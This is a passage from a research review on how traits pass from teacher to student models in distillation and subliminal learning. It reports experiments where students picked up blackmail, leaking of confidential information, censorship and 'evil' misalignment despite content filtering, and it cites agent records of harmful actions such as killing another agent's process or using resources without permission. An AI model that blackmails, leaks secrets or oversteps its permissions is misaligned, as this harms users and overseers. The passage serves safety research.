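These results closely match Google DeepMind's, though the models and teacher were different. The 25.8% combines three training runs, whose rates ranged from 21% to 31%, so the rise over Nemotron's original rate is unlikely to be due to one unusual run. Replacing the completions didn't remove the trait entirely. The rate was still about four times that of Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed in 2% of tests.

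The trait didn't pass on to other students. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of tests after training on Gemma's completions. The researcher suspected that a model needs some assistant training to handle the tools in the scenario, but Nemotron was inconsistent with the tools too, so the difference is unexplained. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller base model from Meta, blackmailed once in 30 attempts, but this is weak evidence because nearly half of the model's completions in the scenario turned into gibberish or stray formatting tokens.

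The attempt to study date confusion failed at an earlier stage. None of the Google models the researcher tried expressed any doubt about the date, not even Gemini 3 Flash, in which Google DeepMind had found the trait. The 64 test documents may have been too few, or of the wrong kind, to bring it out.

Unlike in Google DeepMind's experiment, negative emotion passed on when the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was the Qwen base model. Gemma expresses unusual distress when told it is wrong. The researcher removed all 1,011 records in which a judge found any negative emotion, even at 1 out of 10. The student still showed more distress than one trained on completions from a Llama model. Its outbursts were much milder than Gemma's, and most of its scores above zero were very low.

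Stricter filtering barely helped. The researcher ran the judge several times and removed every record flagged in any run, which nearly doubled the number of deletions to 1,988. The student's average distress fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs. Nearly all of the additional records had scored 2 out of 10 or lower. The difference remained after the researcher adjusted for the length of the student's completions, so longer completions don't fully explain its higher score.

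The two studies may disagree about negative emotion because they used different teachers. Gemma 3 has the trait very strongly, and Google DeepMind's teachers may not have differed enough from one another for their students to differ. The two studies also used students from different model families, which could also explain the disagreement.

### Does a censoring teacher produce a censoring student?

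The replication also tested political censorship. Chinese models often refuse to answer questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or repeat the government's account. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of documented facts when answering 90 such questions. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training.

A judge searched the 20,000 training records for material that is sensitive in China and found only four. After the researcher removed those four and trained the student on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the facts. It must therefore have picked up this behaviour from completions on other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that the behaviour may have come from political material more generally, in which case a broader filter might have worked better.

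Adding examples changed the student much more than removing them had. The researcher wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the original 20,000. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen wrote the completions to the new prompts, and about 5% when they came from Gemma 3, which is more honest on the subject. The new prompts made up only about 3% of the training set, but they covered the subject of the test directly.

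Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) reported the opposite result in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, about a month after Google DeepMind's study. They work for CTGT, a company that sells distilled models. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, then tested whether the student had become more censored.

The test has 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one about another country. One pair covers the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. DeepSeek blamed the Chinese famine largely on bad weather and mismanagement and wouldn't give a death toll, but named Stalin and collectivisation as causes of the Holodomor. Subtracting one question's score from the other's distinguishes a model that avoids China's difficult subjects from one that avoids difficult subjects in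 general.

Models from four American companies scored each completion for censorship from 0 to 100. These are the average scores for the 76 pairs on core political subjects, with the difference calculated pair by pair:

| Model | China | Other country | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on its own corrected text | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
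| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on DeepSeek's text | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The student trained on DeepSeek's text was no more censored than the original. Of the 152 pairs, 76 covered politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on bank deposits in Henan province. Across all the pairs, DeepSeek's difference was +32.02, while the three versions of GPT-OSS-120B ranged from +2.58 to +3.94.

In *Show HN*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the company's founder, posting as cgorlla, said that the model judges' scores correlated closely with 96 human scores. He also claimed that every student stayed within one point of its original model on the political pairs, but the published table shows a difference of 1.8 points for the DeepSeek student. That difference is towards less censorship, so it doesn't weaken the main result.

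A bigger limitation is that the student could have inherited little from this training. The method found the point where the student made a mistake in its reasoning, inserted a hint there, and trained the student on the next 100 tokens of the corrected text. According to a passage of the article that a critic quoted in the same discussion, the data consisted of 220 training prompts, 176 on-policy examples and 181 SFT completions, none of which contained material that is sensitive in China. Even if one student was trained on all the examples and completions, the total was 357, compared with 20,000 in the Llama experiment.

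| | Open replication | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student | Llama 3.2 3B, a base model | GPT-OSS-120B, already an assistant |
| Training prompts | 20,000 on many subjects | 220 on finance |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Censorship compared with a matched question |
| Before and after training | About 1%, then 35% | +0.43, then −1.39 |

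Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. A base model has no settled way of answering political questions, so it may learn one from whatever assistant data it is trained on. GPT-OSS-120B already had one, and a few hundred finance examples may not have been enough to change it. But prior training as an assistant doesn't always protect a model, since Nemotron had also been trained as one and still picked up blackmail.

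The measures could also exaggerate the contrast. The Llama experiment had no matched questions about other countries, so some of the student's denials could be general mistakes by a small model. The 1% starting figure may be misleadingly low, because an untrained base model often rambles without confirming or denying anything.

Several people in the Hacker News discussion found the CTGT result unsurprising because finance is far from the subjects DeepSeek censors. cgorlla replied that this distance was the point of the experiment, since China-related prompts in the training data could have taught the student censorship directly. He also argued that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one. The result is useful to a bank with a similar project, but it doesn't show what would happen to a general assistant trained on DeepSeek's completions.

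It is also unclear how much the student learned from DeepSeek. A copy of GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected text improved just as much at finance. If DeepSeek added no measurable skill, it is less surprising that the student didn't pick up DeepSeek's political habits.

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT has a commercial interest in reassuring companies about distillation, although the models it sells don't use Chinese teachers. The company published its questions, scoring rules and code, so other researchers can check the result. It next plans to use a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student, which would test whether related models pass on censorship more easily. Testing broader training data would require a separate experiment.

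### Deleting harmful actions from agent records

A filter can delete individual steps from the record of an AI agent's work and keep the rest. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested whether this makes the data safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of agents using software tools. In each, the agent overcame an obstacle with a harmful action, such as shutting down another agent's process or using a resource without permission. Gemini then made a filtered version by removing the harmful steps and any references to them.

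For comparison, Gemini wrote a third set of records that were harmless from the start, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote another from the same instructions. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct separately on each set, and on a sample of ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset. The main test came from the same collection as the blackmail scenario and measured how often the model leaked confidential information:

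| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---:|
| No further training | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful, then filtered | 24.6% |
| Harmful, unfiltered | 24.9% |

Filtering made almost no difference. None of the training data showed an agent leaking secrets, so the students weren't copying the tested behaviour directly. But Gemini's harmless records raised leaking by 10.9 points, more than half the 20.3-point increase from its harmful ones. Some of the increase probably comes from the same loss of safety training that may have made the Alpaca-trained students more toxic.

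The remaining gap, about 9 points between the filtered records and Gemini's harmless ones, is the strongest evidence that something survived the filter. Dixit interprets it as a harmful tendency spread throughout each record, possibly in the choice of words or the order of actions. A simpler explanation may be that the filtered records still showed signs of the original plan and had gaps where steps had been removed. Gemini had instructions to keep each record's opening message exactly as it was, and that message listed every tool available to the agent. In the harmful records, the list included tools for checking resources and permissions, which were there to lead the agent to its obstacle.

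A judge found no suspicious tool names in any of the datasets, but an ordinary name can still form part of a pattern. Dixit suggests replacing the names with random synonyms and training again. If leaking then fell, the wording would be at least part of the cause.

The tendency was also narrow. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every student, and no student schemed against its developers in a separate set of tests. Scores on general safety benchmarks worsened by similar amounts for all the students, so they would not have shown which dataset was more dangerous. The leaking rates come from 1,000 attempts per model at a single test prompt, and a different prompt might produce different gaps.

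### What could explain a filter's failure?

Blackmail and date confusion are unlikely to have been in the model before SFT. In Google DeepMind's comparison of teachers, the same base model showed them after SFT on one set of completions but not after SFT on another. If pretraining had made these traits permanent, no choice of SFT data would have removed them.

Removing the examples that show a trait may not stop many ordinary assistant habits from passing on. Two researchers supervised by members of the Google DeepMind team studied behaviours such as presenting both sides of an argument and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They took the version of Olmo 3 from just before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 of its SFT records. They used several methods to score how much each record contributed to a behaviour, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and trained the model again.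 This generally worked no better than removing records at random.

Most of the behaviours appeared even when the researchers trained only on coding problems. Olmo 3 had seen instructions and worked reasoning late in its pretraining, so SFT may have brought out habits the model had already learned. Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and it returned when the researchers added the removed records to the coding data.

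The researchers also checked that their methods could work when the cause was concentrated in one part of the data. They mixed 6,000 records of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful or hostile completions in 18.7% of tests. Removing 6,000 records at random reduced this to 13.9%. A model judge correctly picked out 5,837 of the risky records, and removing its selection reduced the rate to zero. Deleting one faulty phrase from the rare-disease data had also worked because the cause was concentrated there.

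Another explanation is that the SFT prompts leave some behaviour unspecified. A dataset of maths and coding problems, for example, may contain nothing about how to respond to repeated criticism, so the student falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Removing bad examples can't fix this, because the dataset still contains no good ones. This could explain Gemini's negative emotion, which changed with the prompts but hardly with the teacher. It doesn't fit blackmail or date confusion, which changed with the teacher while the prompts stayed the same. It also doesn't fit Gemma's distress, because students trained on similar prompts from Gemma and Llama behaved differently.

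The filter may also miss mild examples. A teacher that becomes distressed under pressure might sound slightly apologetic in ordinary completions, and a student could learn the stronger trait from thousands of these. The stricter filtering of Gemma's completions is evidence against the idea that a more sensitive judge would solve the problem, but it can't rule out signs of the trait too faint to be detected in any of the judging runs. Google DeepMind deleted every flagged date prompt and says it can't tell whether milder examples or something broader made up for the deleted ones.

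A broader explanation is that the student learns a whole character. During pretraining, a model reads text by and about many kinds of people and assistants. According to the persona selection model, further training makes some of these characters more likely and others less likely, depending on how well they fit the data. If the completions fit a character that also tends to blackmail, the student may become more likely to blackmail even if it has seen no examples of it. Deleting a few examples that reveal the trait would do little to change which character fits best, but adding examples of contrary behaviour could make a different character more likely.

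In one version of this theory, the student takes on the teacher's identity and then behaves as pretraining text describes that model. The replication tested this by removing every completion that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The new student no longer tended to identify itself as Gemma, but its responses showed just as much distress. Qwen's pretraining data could also hardly have included the main study of Gemma's distress, because Alibaba released the Qwen base model several days before that study appeared.

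Whether the student infers a character from the completions themselves is harder to test. Date confusion grew steadily as Gemini's share of the data increased, which is mild evidence that it does, but many examples that each show the trait faintly could produce the same curve. The three traits Google DeepMind studied also behaved too differently to come from a single "Gemini" character that a student either adopts or doesn't.

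Subliminal learning could also explain how a trait gets past a content filter. Google DeepMind took its results as evidence against this explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started training from different parameters, and subliminal learning seems to depend on models starting from the same ones.

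## How can a trait pass through data unrelated to it?

A student model that imitates its teacher's text can also become more like the teacher in ways that aren't visible in the text. This effect is called subliminal learning. In the best-known demonstration, a student trained only on its teacher's lists of numbers picked up the teacher's preference for owls. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same parameters, and a short proof explains why for the first training step. Researchers still disagree about how it works over a full training run, and nearly all the evidence comes from traits they deliberately gave the teachers.

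### The owl experiment

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) turn a copy of a model into a teacher. They either fine-tune the copy to have a trait or describe the trait in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers. In the version quoted in a 2026 LessWrong post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the teacher gets three numbers and must continue with up to ten more and no other text.

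A filter discards every completion that breaks the format, such as a list with a word in it, and keeps lists like "285, 574, 384". The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining completions, without the teacher's system prompt. They then ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

When the starting model was GPT-4.1, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026. A student whose teacher had no favourite mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control matters because fine-tuning on numbers could change a model's stated preferences even if the teacher had no favourite.

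The trait also passed through computer code and through written reasoning about maths problems. The most worrying teacher had been trained to write insecure code, which makes a model behave badly on many other subjects. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In the reasoning version, they kept only completions that were correct and showed no sign of misbehaviour, as a developer using a verifier and a content filter would. The student again became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

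Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed signs of the traits. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and tried in-context learning, in which a model reads the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. If the numbers had contained signs of owls that a model could read, putting many of them in a prompt should have had some effect. The trait seems to appear only when training on the numbers changes the model's parameters.

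Tests with different models also suggest that the numbers have no general meaning. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preference to a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not to a student based on Qwen2.5. Preferences also failed to pass between most pairs of different GPT models. They did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

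### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small training step on a teacher's outputs can't move a student away from the teacher if both started from the same parameters. The proof is easiest to follow when the student minimises squared error.

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the outputs of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, and let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters. The teacher acquires its trait by taking one small step $d$ down the gradient of some loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, which is low when a model has the trait:

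$$d=-\varepsilon\,\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_T=\theta_0+d$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to match the teacher on a set of unrelated inputs by reducing

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_T}(x)\big\|^2$$

Let $J$ be the Jacobian at $\theta_0$, a table of how fast each output on these inputs changes with each parameter. Because $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. The gradient of the student's loss is therefore about $-J^\top J d$, and a first step with learning rate $\eta$ is

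$$s=\eta\,J^\top J\,d$$

The inner product of $s$ and $d$ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

$$d^\top s=\eta\,d^\top J^\top J\,d=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. Since $d$ points down the gradient of the trait's loss, the student's step also lowers that loss by about $(\eta/\varepsilon)\|Jd\|^2$. The student gains some of the trait unless $Jd$ is zero, meaning the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for the training inputs. The argument holds even if those inputs have no connection with the trait.

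For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its liking for owls is $a$, and the number it writes is $a+b$. The teacher's training raises $a$ by 0.1, so its number also rises by 0.1. The student is trained on the new number, which doesn't show which parameter changed, so gradient descent raises both equally. Once each has risen by 0.05, the student writes the same number as the teacher and has half the teacher's extra liking for owls.

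Suppose a student from another family outputs the number $b-a$. To raise its number by 0.1, gradient descent raises $b$ by 0.05 and lowers $a$ by 0.05, so this student's preference for owls weakens. When the teacher and student start from different models, the inner product contains two different Jacobians and can have either sign.

Language models output probabilities and train with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, but the result is similar. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) shows that when a student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities, its first step is proportional to $J^\top H J d$, where $H=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ and $p$ contains the student's own probabilities. This vector's inner product with $d$ is the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, which can't be negative either. SFT on unfiltered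 samples follows the same gradient on average, with noise because each sample shows only one token.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers one small step from a shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) explains that every later step begins from different parameters with a different Jacobian, so the student could drift away from the teacher's direction. In the paper's experiments with small image classifiers, students at first did better as the teacher moved further from the starting point, because its outputs became more distinctive, but beyond a certain distance the students did worse.

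Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the pull lasts through a full training run. They used a small classifier from the original study, with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same parameters as the teacher and trained on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. Across 100 runs, the students still classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, when guessing would give about 10%.

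In 78% of its training steps, the student moved slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine between the gradient for matching the meaningless outputs and the gradient for recognising digits was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well. A very weak effect can evidently add up over many steps.

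A shared start doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect, because $\|Jd\|^2$ can be close to zero. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes while still classifying handwritten digits correctly. They then trained students to match the teacher's outputs on digits alone. A very narrow, fully connected student made the clothing mistake at 41% of the teacher's rate. Wider versions picked up less of it, and convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none.

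The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl teachers that were given their trait through a prompt. These teachers have the same parameters as the student, so $d$ is zero. Their outputs differ only because their prompt contains an extra instruction.

### How a prompt can act like a change to the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for cases where the teacher's trait comes from a prompt. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues calculated the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" made to a Qwen model's activations, and used it as a steering vector.

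Steering a teacher with this vector, without any prompt about cats, produced numbers that still passed on the preference. When the prompt was kept but the vector was removed from the teacher's activations, students picked up almost none of the preference. After training, the activations of a student that had picked it up had shifted in much the same direction as the teacher's, and undoing that shift removed over half of the new preference. The prompt therefore acts roughly like a constant vector added to the model's activations, and training can reproduce its effect in the student's parameters.

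This account may also explain why some preferences don't pass on. For four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector couldn't make the original model favour the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference from their teachers either. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain the failures of transfer between models. But the vector doesn't account for the whole effect, and why training reproduces it is still unclear.

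Arbitrary details of a model's parameters also seem to affect transfer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student. This increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, although noise carries no meaning.

### Which tokens carry the trait?

Steering vectors describe what changes inside the student, but not which parts of the training text cause the change. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Blank and colleagues summarise, traced the effect to divergence tokens, the positions in a text where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens.

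Suppose one teacher model has a preference for owls, another has a preference for cats, and both continue the list "845, 778". At most positions, the same next digit is most likely for both teachers, so training a student model on it doesn't favour either animal. At a rare position, the most likely digit might be 3 for the owl teacher and 6 for the cat teacher. Training the student on the 3 pushes it towards any change that makes a 3 more likely there. If the student started with the same parameters as the owl teacher, a stronger preference for owls is one of those changes.

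Researchers can test this by masking the divergence tokens. They give each token a weight $m_t$, set to 0 at divergence tokens and 1 elsewhere, and minimise

$$-\sum_t m_t\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The student still reads the masked tokens as context for later ones, but doesn't learn to predict them. If the trait were spread evenly over the text, most of it would survive the masking. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that Schrodi and colleagues eliminated the effect by masking these tokens. The result shows that the divergence tokens were needed, but doesn't explain why the student learns a preference for owls from them instead of memorising the digits.

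Zur and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, based on entangled tokens. A model scores each possible next token $v$ by the inner product $w_v\cdot h$, where $h$ is its final list of activations and $w_v$ is a vector for that token. Moving $h$ by a small amount $\delta\,w_{\text{owl}}$ raises the score of "owl" but also changes the score of "087" by $\delta\,w_{087}\cdot w_{\text{owl}}$. A vocabulary has many more tokens than $h$ has dimensions, so these vectors can't all be at right angles, and the scores of some unrelated tokens rise together. On this view, a teacher that favours owls writes "087" more often, and a student trained on "087" becomes more likely to say "owl".

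The two explanations differ on whether a trait can pass through training data that contains no entangled tokens. Schrodi and colleagues found that it can, which is evidence against entanglement as the cause. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which it should sometimes do if training had simply made the word "cat" more likely everywhere.

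Entanglement may matter more when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Madl gave teachers a preference for a company or other commercial name and left the name out of the student's training loss. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level. In one model, Madl edited the name's output vector so that it no longer overlapped with those of its entangled neighbours, and the increase almost disappeared. Random edits of the same size had no such effect. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, passed mainly through the model's inner layers, so the route seems to depend on the trait and the training method.

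How a trait passes may also depend on the model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested two sets of small research models, Pythia and an OLMo series related to the Olmo models. They replaced every number in the training completions with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the biased teacher began a completion with it. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection with the prompt. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. Earlier experiments had shuffled a teacher's numbers across its completions and found much weaker transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. In Pythia, then, how often each number appears accounts for much of the transfer, while transfer in larger assistants seems to depend more on where each number appears.

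### More data makes the trait clearer

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that more training data can make a teacher's subliminal traits easier to recover from its students, whereas developers usually expect more data to average out a teacher's quirks. They gave teachers preferences for 16 different animals and trained students on 1,000 to 40,000 of the teachers' number lists. For each student, they measured how much more it favoured each animal than did a matched student whose teacher had no preference.

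With 1,000 examples, the teacher's animal showed the largest increase in only two of the 16 cases. The students often favoured a related animal instead, such as lions when the teacher preferred tigers. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's animal came first in 14 cases. Preferences for plants took more data to transfer. The teacher's plant came first in two of 16 cases with 10,000 examples and in 11 with 100,000.

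Harmful behaviour also increased with scale. Dong and colleagues gave one teacher an "evil" system prompt, trained students on its off-topic completions, and tested them on 300 safety prompts. Three model judges and five people, who didn't know which model had written what, assessed the answers:

| Training examples | Unsafe, by model judges | Unsafe, by people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control, from a teacher without the prompt | 2.0% | 3.3% |
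| 10,000 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% | 38.0% |

A larger dataset also means more training steps, so the researchers ran a separate test with the total fixed at 60,000 records. They varied only how many of the records were distinct, and the traits still grew stronger as that number rose. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* similarly reports that repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times had less effect than training twice on 25,800.

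The post suggests divergence tokens as the reason. Several animals may fit a few of these tokens, but only the teacher's favourite fits them all. Suppose each wrong animal has an even chance of fitting any given token. After three tokens, about two of 15 wrong animals would still fit on average. After ten, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that any did. Repeating the same examples adds no new tokens, so it rules out no more animals.

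A small pilot dataset can therefore look safe when the full one is not. Tests that only sample completions can also miss a trait in its early stages. In one training run described in the post, the student almost never named the cat as its favourite for the first thousand steps, but the probability it gave to "cat" rose steadily from the start.

### How much training must teacher and student share?

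"The same model" can mean several things, because two models may have the same starting parameters, the same pretraining text or the same order of that text. Tang and colleagues separated these using versions of Pythia and OLMo that differ in only some of them. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers under many different settings, and counted the students that favoured the animal more than every control student did:

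| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, same data order, different starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting parameters, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
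| OLMo, same text, different starting parameters | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require shared starting parameters, although the first experiments had suggested it did. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which a student can't move away from its teacher but doesn't rule out transfer in other cases. The effect was still far larger when the teacher and student were the same model. The gains in the last column also exclude every student that failed to beat the controls, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came from training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

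Tang and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved at different points in Pythia's pretraining. When teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, transfer was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. Some checkpoints were better teachers than students. For example, numbers from a teacher based on the 85,000-step checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than they affected that checkpoint itself. So a teacher that barely affects one student may affect another much more.

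A shared model seems to matter less in on-policy distillation. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, a preference for bears passed between models with different starting parameters and pretraining text, and identical models had no consistent advantage. The students' text never mentioned bears, but the teacher still assigned a probability to the word "bear" at every position. In a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it between copies of the same model.

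*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass between different model families when the data is ordinary text on a wide range of subjects.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is mostly a side effect of one training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by leaving a model's original weights $W_0$ fixed and training a small addition to them:

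$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the addition can be, and $\alpha$ controls its size. In their experiments, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both effects weakened at higher and lower ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights directly. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning.

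*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* attributes these failures to the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate throughout, but low ranks need a higher one. With a suitable rate, low ranks passed on the trait from 10,000 examples, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed far more, up to a million. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect in a Pythia model with full fine-tuning, so it is not unique to LoRA.

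The objection about prompts is harder to answer. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with one of three system prompts in place. One introduced the model as Qwen, another introduced it as ChatGPT and the third was empty. They then tested each student with all three. At rank 32, these are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model:

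| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The strong effects appear only when training and testing use the same prompt giving the model a name. Two students with different training both scored 19–20% when the prompt called them ChatGPT, so that prompt may make wolves a more common answer regardless of training. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching on the LoRA addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt.

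This limits the effect less than it may seem to, because with an empty system prompt, the trait became attached to the standard markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, which appear in almost every conversation. A developer who trains and deploys an assistant with the same default prompt would also reproduce the conditions in which the trait is strongest.

The traits tested are a more basic limitation. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple, and that more complex traits need further study. Misaligned teachers and Dong and colleagues' "evil" teacher are closer to a real concern, but researchers gave those teachers their traits deliberately too. A prompt such as "You think about cats all the time" is present while the teacher writes every number. A habit picked up in ordinary training may have a much weaker influence on unrelated text.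 Real teachers also have many traits at once, and when Dong and colleagues gave a teacher several, the traits competed with one another instead of passing on independently.

Another LessWrong post, *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, calls the effect "very brittle" because changing any one of many variables can remove it. According to the post, nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on. The steering test by Blank and colleagues can partly predict this, but only for a trait someone has already thought to look for.

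Many filtered datasets don't meet the conditions that favour the effect, because the teacher and student models come from different companies. A developer that trains on text from its own models, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1, comes much closer to meeting them.

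## Does hidden transfer happen between different model families?

A trait can pass between model families through training data from ordinary, useful tasks, but less reliably than between copies of one model. In the clearest demonstration, student models learned from teacher models' correct answers to science questions. Students of a teacher that tolerated harm to people became more tolerant of it than students of a more cautious teacher. The effect varied widely between teacher-student pairs, and it may have come from ordinary differences in style or reasoning that the filter wasn't designed to catch.

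### Number lists and everyday questions

Training on number lists seldom transfers a trait from one model family to another. Blank and colleagues tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transferred between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions. In four of the six tests, the student named the teacher's animal less often than the untrained model did, and the largest rise was only from 11.9% to 13.2%.

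Everyday text can also fail to transfer a skill between model families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 trained to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. Training on its answers to the Alpaca prompts improved this skill in another copy of Qwen3.6, but a student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student whose teacher hadn't had the extra training. The Nemotron model could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

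Tang and colleagues found some transfer of animal preferences through number lists between Pythia and OLMo, but only 14% of students beat every control student, with a median gain of 2.5 points. On-policy distillation worked far more often, passing on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Many of these pairs were related models, such as two sizes of Pythia. When the researchers removed animal names from one version of the loss, almost no preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

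### Science answers from altered teachers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used data much closer to a real filtered dataset. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B to give opposite endings to the same 22 unfinished sentences about decisions at work. For a sentence about a change with a 2% chance of injuring someone, the harm-avoiding copy learned to wait until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting copy learned to go ahead. During training, the researchers disturbed each copy's activations to push it towards the opposite ending, so that it would learn its own ending more firmly. A control copy learned neutral habits, such as giving distances in metres instead of feet.

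The original model and all three copies then answered 16,364 science and maths questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version answered correctly at least once. From these they built three training sets, one each from the first correct completions of the original model, the harm-accepting copy and the harm-avoiding copy. None of the sets contained harmful requests or refusals.

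The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B is an older model from the teacher's family, so only the other two test transfer between families.

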